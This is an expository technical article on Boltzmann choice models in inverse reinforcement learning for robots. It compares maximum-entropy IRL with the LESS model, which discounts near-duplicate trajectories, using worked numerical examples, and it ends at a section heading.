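# Discounting similar trajectories in Boltzmann models of human demonstrations and corrections to robots

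## How robots infer preferences from demonstrations and corrections

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the robot searches for movements that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person supplies examples of good behaviour, and the robot estimates the reward function that would explain them. This helps when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. The method also works at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters.

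To infer preferences from demonstrations and corrections, a robot needs a model of how a person with given preferences behaves. People rarely move optimally, especially when they steer an arm with many joints, so roboticists usually assume that people choose movements partly at random, with better movements more likely. In the most common version, the Boltzmann model, the probability of a whole movement is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Roboticists disagree about how such a model should account for many of the available movements being almost the same.

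### The mug and the laptop

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to take hold of a seven-jointed robot arm and move a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers told them what to care about, such as keeping the cup near the table or away from the laptop.

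A trajectory, written ξ, is a complete movement from start to end, here from shelf to table. The computer stores it as a list of numbers, with seven joint angles for each moment. Hardly anyone has preferences about joint angles, so the designer picks a few measurable properties of the trajectory, called its features φ(ξ), and assumes that the person cares about those. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used three. The efficiency feature adds up the squared speed along the path, so a longer path has a higher value than a shorter one covered in the same time. The table feature adds up the distance from the table. The laptop feature adds up max(0, L − d) over all moments, where d is the distance from the laptop. This amount is zero outside an imaginary sphere of radius L around the laptop and grows as the arm moves further inside it.

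The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = θ·φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + θ₃φ₃(ξ)

The weights θ are the reward parameters, which the robot has to learn. All three features here measure something a person might want less of, so the weights are negative or zero. Someone worried about spilling coffee on the laptop has a large negative weight on the laptop feature, and someone in a hurry has most of the weight on efficiency. (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes only the sign.) In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat θ as a hidden fact about the person that can vary between users, between tasks and even from day to day.

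The robot can only learn preferences that its features can express. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues gave their system a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the system had no feature for this, so its belief stayed spread almost evenly over every candidate θ. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes the same limitation and uses spoken or written corrections to add missing features. The features also determine which trajectories the robot treats as similar.

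### From Luce's rule to the Boltzmann model

The formula for noisy choice comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option o has a positive value v(o), and that a person picks it with probability

P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

where the sum runs over the choice set, meaning all the options the person chooses among. An option worth 3 beside an option worth 1 wins three times in four.

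Luce derived this rule from an axiom about choosing from a set *A* that contains a smaller set *B*. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states that, for any option *a* in *B*, the probability of choosing *a* from *A* equals the probability that the choice from *A* is in *B*, times the probability of choosing *a* from *B* alone. The axiom is equivalent to requiring that the odds of choosing *a* over another option *b* stay the same whatever else is available. A new option therefore takes probability from *a* and *b* in proportion to what each already had, even if it closely resembles one and has nothing in common with the other.

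Luce also proved that, if each option has some chance of being chosen over any other, the axiom holds exactly when P(o) = exp(α(o)) / Σ exp(α(o′)) for some score α. The theorem guarantees only that such a score exists, so making α proportional to the reward is a further assumption about how people choose.

Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always picks the best option, but each option's reward includes a random term that the person knows but the observer cannot see. If those terms follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the observer sees choices with exactly these exponential probabilities. The randomness then reflects the observer's ignorance, and the person may be making no mistakes.

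Put trajectories in the place of options and the result is the Boltzmann model:

p(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

β is the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely, whatever its reward. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest reward. The data can determine only the product of β and θ, because doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore fix the length of θ at one before they compare values of β.

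Current robotics still uses this model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which has robots request further demonstrations where the earlier ones taught them too little, starts from the same linear reward and exponential probabilities. But *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that Luce's rule models decisions among discrete, different options, whereas trajectories form a continuum in which each one is nearly identical to its neighbours.

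### The normaliser

Z(θ), the quantity under the line, is the normaliser. It is the total weight of everything the person could have done:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ·φ(ξ′)) dξ′

with the integral running over all trajectories in the choice set. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It would be harmless if it were a constant, but it changes with θ, so a robot that compares two candidate values of θ needs it for both.

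Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a seven-jointed arm. If each joint could take only ten positions, the arm would have ten million poses, and a path of just 20 poses could run in 10¹⁴⁰ ways. Rawat and Rust describe the same growth for decision problems in general, where a grid with N points along each of d dimensions has N to the power d cells. The integral also has no convenient formula, because the distance from the laptop depends on the joint angles through the whole geometry of the arm, and many combinations of angles would drive the arm into the cupboard.

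Practitioners replace the integral with a sum over a sample of trajectories. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues drew random weight vectors, used a standard trajectory optimiser to find a good path for each, and used the resulting 1,500 trajectories as the sample. They concede that this way of sampling has no theoretical justification, though they found that it works well in practice. The sample becomes the choice set, so the probabilities depend on how many sampled paths lie on each side of the laptop.

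### Prediction and inference

A robot can run this model in two directions. Both start from a belief b(θ), a probability for each candidate set of weights.

Prediction goes from preferences to behaviour. The robot does not know θ, so it averages over its belief:

p(ξ) = Σ b(θ) p(ξ | θ)

Inference goes from behaviour to preferences. The robot watches the person carry out a trajectory ξ and applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's old probability by how likely that candidate made the observed movement:

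b′(θ) = b(θ) p(ξ | θ) / Σ b(θ′) p(ξ | θ′)

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates both. The mug can take only two paths, a direct one over the laptop and a detour around it, and the two features are effort and closeness to the laptop. The person is either careful, with weights (−1, −3), or hurried, with weights (−1, 0), and β is 1.

| Path | Effort | Closeness to laptop | Reward if careful | Reward if hurried |
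| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A careful person takes the detour with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88, and a hurried person takes it with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹), or 0.27. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two types of person, it predicts the detour with probability 0.57, the average of these values.

Now the person takes the detour. The new probability of "careful" is 0.5 × 0.88 divided by (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), or 0.77, and the robot now expects a detour next time with probability 0.74. The strength of the update depends on β. With β at 3, the same observation would have raised "careful" to 0.95, and with β at 0, the robot would have learned nothing.

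The detour earns a reward of −2 under both hypotheses, so the numerator of the Boltzmann formula is the same for the careful person and the hurried one. All of the evidence comes from the normaliser, which is about 0.15 for the careful person and 0.50 for the hurried one. The normaliser is larger for the hurried person because that person had a better option than the detour, so taking the detour suggests that the person is careful. What the robot infers from a movement therefore depends on which alternatives it counts and how heavily it weights them.

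### Demonstrations and corrections

In a demonstration, the person produces the whole movement, and the robot can analyse it afterwards. In a correction, the person changes part of a movement while it runs, by a push or other intervention. For example, the robot is carrying the mug along a path planned from its current estimate of θ, and the person shoves the arm away from the laptop. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the person prefers a somewhat different path by enough to be worth the effort of pushing, and their robot revises θ and replans during the same task. A correction is therefore evidence relative to the robot's own plan, whereas a demonstration has no such reference path. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) accordingly models a correction as a localised comparison between the robot's trajectory and the improved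 one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) adds that several pushes can carry more information when interpreted together than when interpreted separately. Corrections can mislead the robot because someone who means only to lower the mug may also tilt it. Demonstrations can mislead it because people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers now have sizeable records of corrections, such as the 876 corrected trajectories used in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), which come from a study in which 120 people supervised a seven-jointed arm.

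### The disagreement over near-duplicates

The two paths in the worked example were clearly different, but a real arm can take countless detours around the laptop, many of them a millimetre apart. Trajectories with identical or almost identical features are near-duplicates. The Boltzmann model adds a full term to the normaliser for each one, so one side of the laptop can gain probability just because many near-duplicates pass on that side.

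One approach is to leave the model unchanged and count each near-duplicate trajectory in full, because the person really could have chosen it. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues think that near-duplicates should share roughly the weight of one option. Their model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its surroundings are in feature space. Another approach keeps Luce's rule but redefines the options, so that the person first chooses between passing the laptop on the left and passing it on the right, then chooses a particular path.

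Both remedies require deciding which trajectories count as the same, and the paths alone may not be enough to decide this. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) argue in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that whether two options are duplicates depends on the person's choices, not on the objects. A red bus and a yellow bus are duplicates for a traveller who only wants to arrive, but not for one who cares about colour.

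## The case for weighting trajectories by reward alone

Leaving the Boltzmann model unchanged avoids the need to decide which trajectories count as the same. Two paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, whether they run a millimetre apart or on opposite sides of a laptop. The best argument for this rule comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the method of that name and tested it on taxi drivers' routes.

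### Matching averages and assuming nothing more

Suppose a robot watches many demonstrations and computes the average value of each feature. If its own behavior has the same averages, it earns the same average reward as the people it watched, whatever weights they give the features, because the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Ziebart and colleagues took this guarantee from earlier work by Abbeel and Ng. But many distributions over paths have the same feature averages, so matching the averages does not determine which distribution the robot should use.

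Suppose the mug can take one direct path over the laptop or either of two detours, and the only feature is closeness to the laptop, which is 1 for the direct path and 0 for the detours. If the average closeness in the demonstrations is 0.2, the direct path must have probability 0.2, and the two detours must share the other 0.8. Giving all of the 0.8 to one detour would match the average, but it would imply that people prefer that detour, and the robot has no evidence that they do. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Each detour then gets 0.4.

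The general solution takes one step of calculus. To maximise the entropy while holding the feature averages at their demonstrated values and the total probability at one, attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, λ for the total) and set the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) to zero:

−ln p(ξ) − 1 + θ·φ(ξ) + λ = 0

Solving for p(ξ) gives exp(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), which is the Boltzmann model with β absorbed into θ. The reward parameters are the multipliers that make the averages match. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood gives the same result, because the slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature average minus the model's, which is zero when the two match. When actions have predictable results, the problem is also convex, so the search for θ cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

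This derivation needs no theory of human error, only an observer who does not favour one path over another without evidence. However, what counts as an even spread depends on which paths the robot lists. If the list had eight nearly identical detours instead of two, each would have a probability of 0.1, and the inferred weight on closeness would go from −0.69 to +0.69, as if people liked carrying coffee over a laptop.

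Ziebart and colleagues had GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, and tested them on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the most probable route under their model covered 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77.3% for a model of separate choices at each junction and 72.4% for the fastest route. The average log probability of the real routes was −6.85 under their model and −7.91 under the junction-by-junction model, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under theirs.

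These gains are real, though the improvement in matching routes is small. They are weak evidence about near-duplicates, because none of the competing models discounted overlapping routes. Ziebart and colleagues also ran their model on a fixed class of reasonably good paths rather than all possible paths, partly for speed and to limit routes that go in circles.

### The fork

In the junction-by-junction model, the probability of taking action a at junction s is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the reward of the best route from s that starts with a. Ziebart and colleagues object to this model using a map of three equally good routes from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split later. The best routes along the two roads are equally good, so each road gets probability 1/2. Route 3 therefore has probability 1/2, and routes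 1 and 2 have 1/4 each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3. The junction-by-junction model also gives the same routes different probabilities on the return trip from B to A.

The junction-by-junction model can even give a worse route the highest probability. If the reward of route 3 were 0.5 lower than that of the other routes, the model would give it a probability of 0.38, against 0.31 for each of the better routes. Machine-learning researchers call this problem label bias.

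The arithmetic is right, but the trouble comes from Q*, and a person could decide one junction at a time without it. Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, write the total weight of all paths onward from s as

Z(s) = Σ exp(β r(s, a)) Z(s′)

where the sum runs over the actions available at s, r(s, a) is the reward of the step, and s′ is where it leads. Someone who picks each action in proportion to its term in this sum follows the trajectory-level Boltzmann model exactly. At the fork, the shared road leads to two routes and the other road to one, so the driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and every route ends up with a third. Ziebart and colleagues compute their own probabilities with the same recursion. The two models therefore differ in how the driver values a road: by the best route beyond it, or by the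 combined weight of all of them.

When routes 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, LESS is meant to give half the probability to route 3, which is the split that Ziebart and colleagues call a defect. Transport researchers also want this split when two routes are nearly the same. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) uses a well-known test network with three equally good routes, two of which overlap. If the overlap is 5%, it is reasonable to give each route a third. At 95%, the two are physically almost one route, so a reasonable split is about a half for the separate route and a quarter for each of the others. The ordinary logit model, as economists call the Boltzmann formula, gives each route a third in both cases. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion and Its Application to Transportation Networks* (2020) calls such predictions unrealistic for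 the same reason.

Both sides have a point, because the fork alone does not determine how similar the routes are. Routes 1 and 2 might share ten metres of road and then go round opposite sides of a lake, which would make it sensible to give each of the three routes a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model would still group routes 1 and 2, because it groups paths by where they branch. Ziebart and colleagues have a good argument against that, but it does not apply to a model that groups paths by the features of the whole journey, since that model would keep paths separate if they merely start out together.

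### An argument from axioms

Another defence derives the formula from rules of consistent choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) does this for an agent choosing among at least three actions, each with a known value q. The main axiom, a slightly stronger form of Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds of choosing action a over action b depend only on the difference between their values. A second axiom, monotonicity, requires that a better action be more probable than a worse one.

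Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference in value is d. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c, so

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd), which give the Boltzmann formula. With only two actions, no third comparison constrains the odds, so many other formulas would satisfy the axioms.

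A practical benefit, according to Pitis, is that a designer can add or remove actions without changing the odds among the rest. Some popular methods lack this property, including Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Pitis gives an example in which the odds of a over b under Thompson sampling fall from 3:1 to 2:1 when a third action becomes available.

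The theorem gives the unweighted model limited support. Pitis uses the axioms to constrain how an agent should choose, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of modeling how people do choose. A robot that interprets someone's movements needs a theory of how people do choose. Pitis also applies the axioms to actions at a single moment, and leaves open whether independence at each moment implies independence among whole trajectories.

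For continuous actions, the formula holds only relative to a reference measure, which sets how much each region of possible actions counts before rewards are considered. Pitis calls this measure an additional modelling input. For a robot arm, counting joint angles evenly would give different predictions from counting hand positions evenly, even with the same rewards. Weighting by reward alone therefore still requires the designer to choose a reference measure, and counting joint angles evenly is one such choice.

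Pitis names similar options as the main case where the independence axiom fails. If a language model chooses among 11 equally good replies, and 10 of them are paraphrases of each other, the Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the one reply with a different meaning about 9%.

### The price of near-copies

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues describe the simplest case of the same problem for movement. A person can reach a goal by a left path or an equally good right path, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added that are just as good and closely resemble the right one, each of the four gets 0.25, which halves the probability of going left. LESS would keep it close to 0.5.

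Together, n copies of a path with reward R have a weight of n exp(βR), which equals exp(β(R + ln(n)/β)). The group therefore has the same probability as a single path whose reward is higher by ln(n)/β. The table shows the effect when there is one path on the left and n equally good copies on the right.

| Copies on the right | Probability of left | Bonus for right, β = 1 | Bonus for right, β = 5 |
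| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 3.40 | 0.68 |

These bonuses can outweigh an important preference. The careful person in the earlier mug example took the detour with probability 0.88. With eight near-copies of the direct path, the model predicts that this person will carry coffee over the laptop 52% of the time, and with 30 near-copies, 80% of the time.

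A higher β shrinks the bonus, so a clearly better path becomes the most likely once β is high enough. Raising β makes no difference between equally good options, as the table's second column shows. Rahme and Adams work through a small decision tree in which the first action leads to two of the best outcomes, the second to one, and the third to none. As β goes to infinity, the trajectory-level model gives these actions probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An agent that looked only at the best outcome of each action would split evenly between the first two.

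The bonus comes from the hidden random term in the economists' account of the formula. Someone with n equally good options gets n independent draws of this term and can expect the best draw to be exactly ln(n)/β higher than a single one. Independence is a reasonable assumption for 30 different restaurants, but 30 paths a millimetre apart would have almost the same hidden term, so the extra paths offer the person almost nothing. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes this independence as a very strong assumption.

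Pitis instead interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose. Some researchers think that having many good paths on one side is itself a reason to choose that side. Rawat and Rust doubt the general idea because they see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices, beyond the rewards those choices bring.

Transport modellers routinely remove the bonus. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses a correction called path size logit, which adds the logarithm of a route's path size to its reward. The modeller calculates path size by taking each link's share of the route's length, dividing it by the number of available routes that use the link, and adding up the results. A route that shares no links with other routes has a path size of 1 and keeps its full weight. If n routes are identical, each has a path size of 1/n, so the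 correction is −ln(n), which cancels the bonus exactly.

Where paths can loop, the bonus may have no limit. Ziebart and colleagues note that the normaliser can be infinite even when every step has a negative reward. Their road network had about three onward moves per road segment, which allows up to 3ᵀ paths of T steps. If each step has reward −c and β is 1, those paths have a combined weight of up to 3ᵀ exp(−cT), which grows with T when c is below ln 3, or about 1.10. Long, aimless drives could then together outweigh all the direct ones, despite their lower rewards. Ziebart and colleagues point out that reward weights fitted to trips that actually end avoid this problem.

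### Goals that many paths reach

The bonus also distorts predictions about where a person is heading. Suppose someone may be moving the mug to a shelf or to a table. Thirty paths lead to the shelf, three lead to the table, and all 33 have the same reward. A single Boltzmann distribution over all the paths gives the shelf a probability of 30/33, or about 0.91, before the person has moved.

The usual remedy is to normalise separately for each goal. The robot starts with a prior probability P(g) for each goal g, and divides the weights of the paths to g by their own total. The number of paths to the shelf then has no effect on how likely the shelf is at the start. Ziebart and colleagues predict taxi destinations in this way. After a cab has driven from A to B, the probability of destination g is proportional to

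P(g) × Z(B→g) / Z(A→g)

where Z(B→g) is the total weight of all routes from B to g. The denominator cancels the advantage of destinations that many routes reach.

The two methods can assign the higher probability to different goals. If the first part of the person's movement fits ten of the 30 shelf paths and two of the three table paths, a single distribution over all 33 gives the shelf 10/12, or 0.83. With separate normalisers and equal priors, the movement has probability 1/3 for someone going to the shelf and 2/3 for someone going to the table, so the table gets 0.67.

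Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, make this point for agents that must imitate a person after a single demonstration. The places a person passes through most often may not be where they want to go, so an agent has to consider how hard each goal is to reach, which the goal's normaliser accounts for. They prove that an existing method that ignores the normaliser can confuse one demonstrator's policy with another's, even if it has learned the best policy for every reward. Their own method also imitated better in simulation, but the normaliser explains only part of the gap, because the existing method improved but still fell short when they gave it the goal that their own had inferred.

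Separate normalisers do not solve the laptop problem. The paths to the left and right of the laptop lead to the same goal and share one normaliser, so the side with more near-duplicate paths still gets extra probability.

### Why some regions are more crowded

If every path had equally many near-copies, all paths would get the same bonus and the predictions would not change. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for movement, because spaces of trajectories are continuous but have edges. For example, suppose a joint turns from 0 to 180 degrees, and positions within 10 degrees of each other count as similar. A joint at 90 degrees has similar positions on both sides, but a joint at its limit has them on only one side, so it has half as many. A pose with all seven joints at their limits therefore has one half to the seventh power, or 1/128, as many similar poses as one with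 every joint at 90 degrees.

Obstacles create edges as well. If the hand has 10 centimetres of room to pass on the left and 20 on the right, the right side has twice as much room at that moment, which is worth a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, when β is 1. If the passage lasted 20 moments and the hand's position could vary freely at each one, the right side would have 2²⁰ times as many paths, about a million, and a bonus of 13.9. The true bonus is smaller because real movements are smooth and the efficiency feature penalises zigzags, but the wider side still gains from its width as well as from any reward it offers.

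The features also cause crowding. The laptop feature described earlier is zero whenever the arm stays outside a sphere of radius L. A path that just misses the sphere therefore has the same value as one that passes a metre away, while paths through the sphere have a range of values. The number of trajectories at zero depends on L, which the designer chooses.

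## The case for discounting near-identical trajectories

The argument for correcting this kind of crowding is that the reward depends only on a trajectory's features. Two paths with the same features are therefore the same option to the person, so adding the second should not make the person more likely to go that way. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues adapted a rule from economics to turn this argument into a formula, LESS.

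### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues call their theory of choice the attribute rule. A person first chooses an attribute, such as being a bus, and then chooses one of the options that have it. Both choices follow Luce's rule, so the probability of choosing option o is

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] · [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option o. The value w(x) measures how desirable x is, and the intensity s(x, o) measures how strongly o has x, usually as 0 or 1. The first bracket is the probability of choosing x from all the available attributes, and the second is the probability of choosing o from the options that have x.

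Suppose a traveller gives "bus" a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, and does not care about colour. The traveller choosing between one bus and one train takes the bus with probability 0.6. If two more buses in other colours are added, the probability of taking some bus is still 0.6, so each bus gets 0.2 and the train keeps its 0.4. Luce's rule with the same values would cut the train's probability to 2/11, or about 0.18.

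An option can also have several attributes. In another of Gul and colleagues' examples, one airline flies to two destinations and two rivals fly to one each. A traveller who likes both destinations equally, and has no preference between airlines, picks the larger airline with probability 3/4 when it competes with either rival alone, and 1/2 when it competes with both. Luce's rule cannot produce this pattern, because if the traveller favours the larger airline 3 to 1 over each rival, the rule implies a probability of 3/5 when all three compete.

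A theorem supports the attribute rule, just as Pitis's theorem supports the Boltzmann formula. Gul and colleagues assume that adding a duplicate of an available option does not change the odds among unrelated options, and that Luce's independence holds between options that have nothing in common. If the available options are varied enough, only attribute rules satisfy both assumptions. Deciding between the Boltzmann model and the attribute rule therefore depends on whether independence should extend to duplicates, and an appeal to consistent choice does not settle that.

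Gul and colleagues also prove that every attribute rule describes a person who always picks the option with the highest utility, where utilities vary at random. The economists' explanation of noisy choice therefore still holds, except that exact duplicates share one hidden random term instead of each having its own.

Gul and colleagues add a consistency axiom for decisions that people make in stages. Under this axiom, postponing the choice between two options does not change the probability of choosing a third. This avoids the defect that Ziebart and colleagues found in the junction-by-junction model.

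### Identical features

To apply the attribute rule to movement, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues treat a trajectory's whole list of feature values as its single attribute. The value of that attribute is exp R(φ(ξ)), where R is the reward with β already multiplied in. The intensity is 1 for trajectories with exactly those features and 0 for all others. Each trajectory has only one attribute, so the outer sum has a single term:

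P(ξ) = [exp R(φ(ξ)) / Σ exp R(φ′)] · [1 / n(ξ)]

Here the sum runs over the distinct feature lists in a finite sample, and n(ξ) is the number of trajectories that have the same features as ξ, including ξ itself. If no two trajectories have the same features, n(ξ) is always 1 and the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model. If 30 trajectories have the same features, together they get the weight of one trajectory.

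Dividing by n removes the ln(n)/β bonus, as the path size correction does for identical routes. However, path size measures similarity by the roads that routes share, whereas LESS measures it by their features. Two routes on opposite sides of a town, with the same length and number of turns, could be duplicates under LESS and completely separate under path size.

This version of LESS treats the whole feature list as one attribute, so it can't represent partial overlap like that of the larger airline, which shares a different destination with each rival. Two paths that pass the laptop at the same distance but differ slightly in length count as having nothing in common. LESS also relies on features that the designer supplies before the person has chosen anything, whereas Gul and colleagues infer attributes from choices.

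### Similar features

Movements of a real arm hardly ever have exactly equal features, so n(ξ) would nearly always be 1 and the discount would do nothing. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues therefore replace the all-or-nothing intensity with a similarity that falls off smoothly with distance:

s(φ(ξ), ξ′) = exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The double bars denote the distance between the two trajectories in feature space, and σ is the bandwidth. Identical trajectories have a similarity of 1. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Adding up these similarities gives a soft count of near-duplicates, which takes the place of n(ξ):

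p(ξ) ∝ exp R(φ(ξ)) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

This is the LESS model. The integral is the feature density of ξ, and ∝ means that the weights still have to be divided by their total. Bobu's doctoral thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), presents the same derivation and allows other similarity functions, as long as they are symmetric and never negative, and no trajectory is more similar to ξ than ξ is to itself. A designer could compare whole paths by treating the path itself as the feature list.

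Gul and colleagues' theorem no longer supports LESS when the discount is extended from identical paths to similar ones. Suppose there is one path on the left and three similar paths on the right, all equally good but with different features. If the attribute rule changed only by using graded similarities as intensities, there would be four equally valuable attributes, and the left path would get probability 1/4 however similar the right paths were. LESS discounts the right paths because it drops the separate choice of an attribute and divides each path's own weight by its density.

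As a result, LESS satisfies the assumption about duplicates only approximately. Suppose there are one left path and two right paths, all equally good, and the right paths have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. LESS gives the left path a probability of 0.429. Adding an exact copy of one of the right paths should not change this, but it raises the probability to 0.435. This error is far smaller than the Boltzmann model's, which drops from 0.33 to 0.25. Still, a defence of LESS cannot rely on the theorem and has to rest on how well the formula predicts behaviour.

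### The calculation

A computer works with a finite sample of trajectories, so the integral becomes a sum:

1. Draw a sample of N trajectories and compute the features of each.
2. Choose a bandwidth σ.
3. For each trajectory, add up its similarities to all N trajectories, including itself. The total is its feature density D(ξ), which is at least 1.
4. For each candidate θ, give every trajectory the weight exp(βθ·φ(ξ)) / D(ξ), and divide by the sum of the weights.

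Prediction and Bayesian inference then proceed as before. The density does not depend on θ, so the robot needs to compute it only once for each sample of trajectories. With the 1,500 trajectories that Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used, the robot would compare about 1.1 million pairs, which is little work for a computer.

Suppose there is one path on the left and three on the right, all with equal rewards, and the left path has no similarity to the others. The left path then has a density of 1 and a weight of 1. If the three right paths are fully similar, each has a density of 3 and a weight of 1/3. The weights add up to 2, so the left path has a probability of 1/2 and each right path has 1/6. If the right paths have a pairwise similarity of only 0.5, each has a density of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a weight of 1/2. The weights then add up to 2.5, so the left path has a probability of 0.40 and each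 right path has 0.20.

| Similarity among right paths | Left, against 3 right paths | Left, against 30 right paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Boltzmann) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Partial similarity is enough to keep a large number of copies from dominating the prediction. If each pair of right paths has a similarity of s, their combined weight cannot exceed 1/s, however many there are. With a similarity of 0.5, the left path therefore keeps a probability of at least 1/3. The careful person in the mug example would take the direct path over the laptop 12% of the time if there were only one such path. With 30 near-copies of it, the Boltzmann model predicts 80%, while LESS predicts 13% if the copies have a similarity of 0.9.

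These numbers require a feature that distinguishes left from right. With only efficiency, table distance and laptop distance, a mirror-image path on the left could have the same feature values as the paths on the right, and LESS would give it 0.25, as the Boltzmann model does.

LESS can also make a better path less likely than a worse one. If β is 1 and an isolated path has a reward 1 lower than each of three identical paths, the isolated path has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, while each of the three has a weight of 0.33. This violates Pitis's monotonicity axiom. The violation matters little if the person sees the three paths as one option, because together they still have a probability of 0.73, but it matters more if the person sees them as different.

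The discount also varies within a group. Suppose the three right paths lie in a row in feature space, so that neighbours have a similarity of 0.5 and the two ends have a similarity of 0.06. The middle path has more close neighbours, so it gets a probability of 0.18 and the end paths get 0.23 each. LESS therefore predicts that people will slightly favour the outermost paths of a group even when all of them are equally good, which the original argument about duplicates gives no reason to expect.

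### Counting features instead of movements

Some further consequences follow from the formula alone, without any experiment. Let ρ(φ) be the density of possible trajectories with features φ. The Boltzmann model gives each of those trajectories a weight of exp R(φ), so the probability of seeing features φ is proportional to

ρ(φ) exp R(φ)

When the bandwidth is narrow but still wide enough to include many trajectories, the LESS density is nearly proportional to ρ(φ). Dividing by it cancels ρ(φ) and leaves exp R(φ). Before the reward is applied, LESS therefore gives equal weight to possible feature values, whereas the Boltzmann model gives equal weight to possible trajectories. In Pitis's terms, LESS uses a different reference measure.

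Suppose laptop closeness runs from 0 to 1 and is the only feature. Of 1,000 sampled paths, 900 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 100 are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. For someone who does not care about the laptop, the Boltzmann model gives a probability of 0.9 that closeness will be below 0.5, because nine in ten paths are in that range. LESS gives a probability of about 0.5, because the range covers half of the possible values.

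The Boltzmann prediction seems more sensible for this person, because someone who ignores the laptop will take whichever path is convenient, and most convenient paths may well pass at a distance. LESS makes more sense for someone who first decides how close to go and then picks a path at that distance. By Gul and colleagues' standard, closeness is not an attribute for a person who ignores it, so paths that differ only in closeness should be duplicates. LESS treats them as different because it uses the same density for every θ. A designer could instead scale each feature by the size of its weight in θ before measuring distances. This would fit the original theory better, but the robot would need a separate density for each candidate θ, which would take more computing time.

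The cancellation also fails near the edges of the feature space. At the limit of a feature's range, a trajectory has neighbours on only one side, so its measured density is about half the true density and LESS gives it up to twice the intended weight. In a corner where three features reach their limits, the factor can be as high as eight. This matters because a reward that is a weighted sum of features is always highest somewhere on the edge. When β is 1, a factor of eight has the same effect as adding about 2.1 units of reward.

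### The scale of the features

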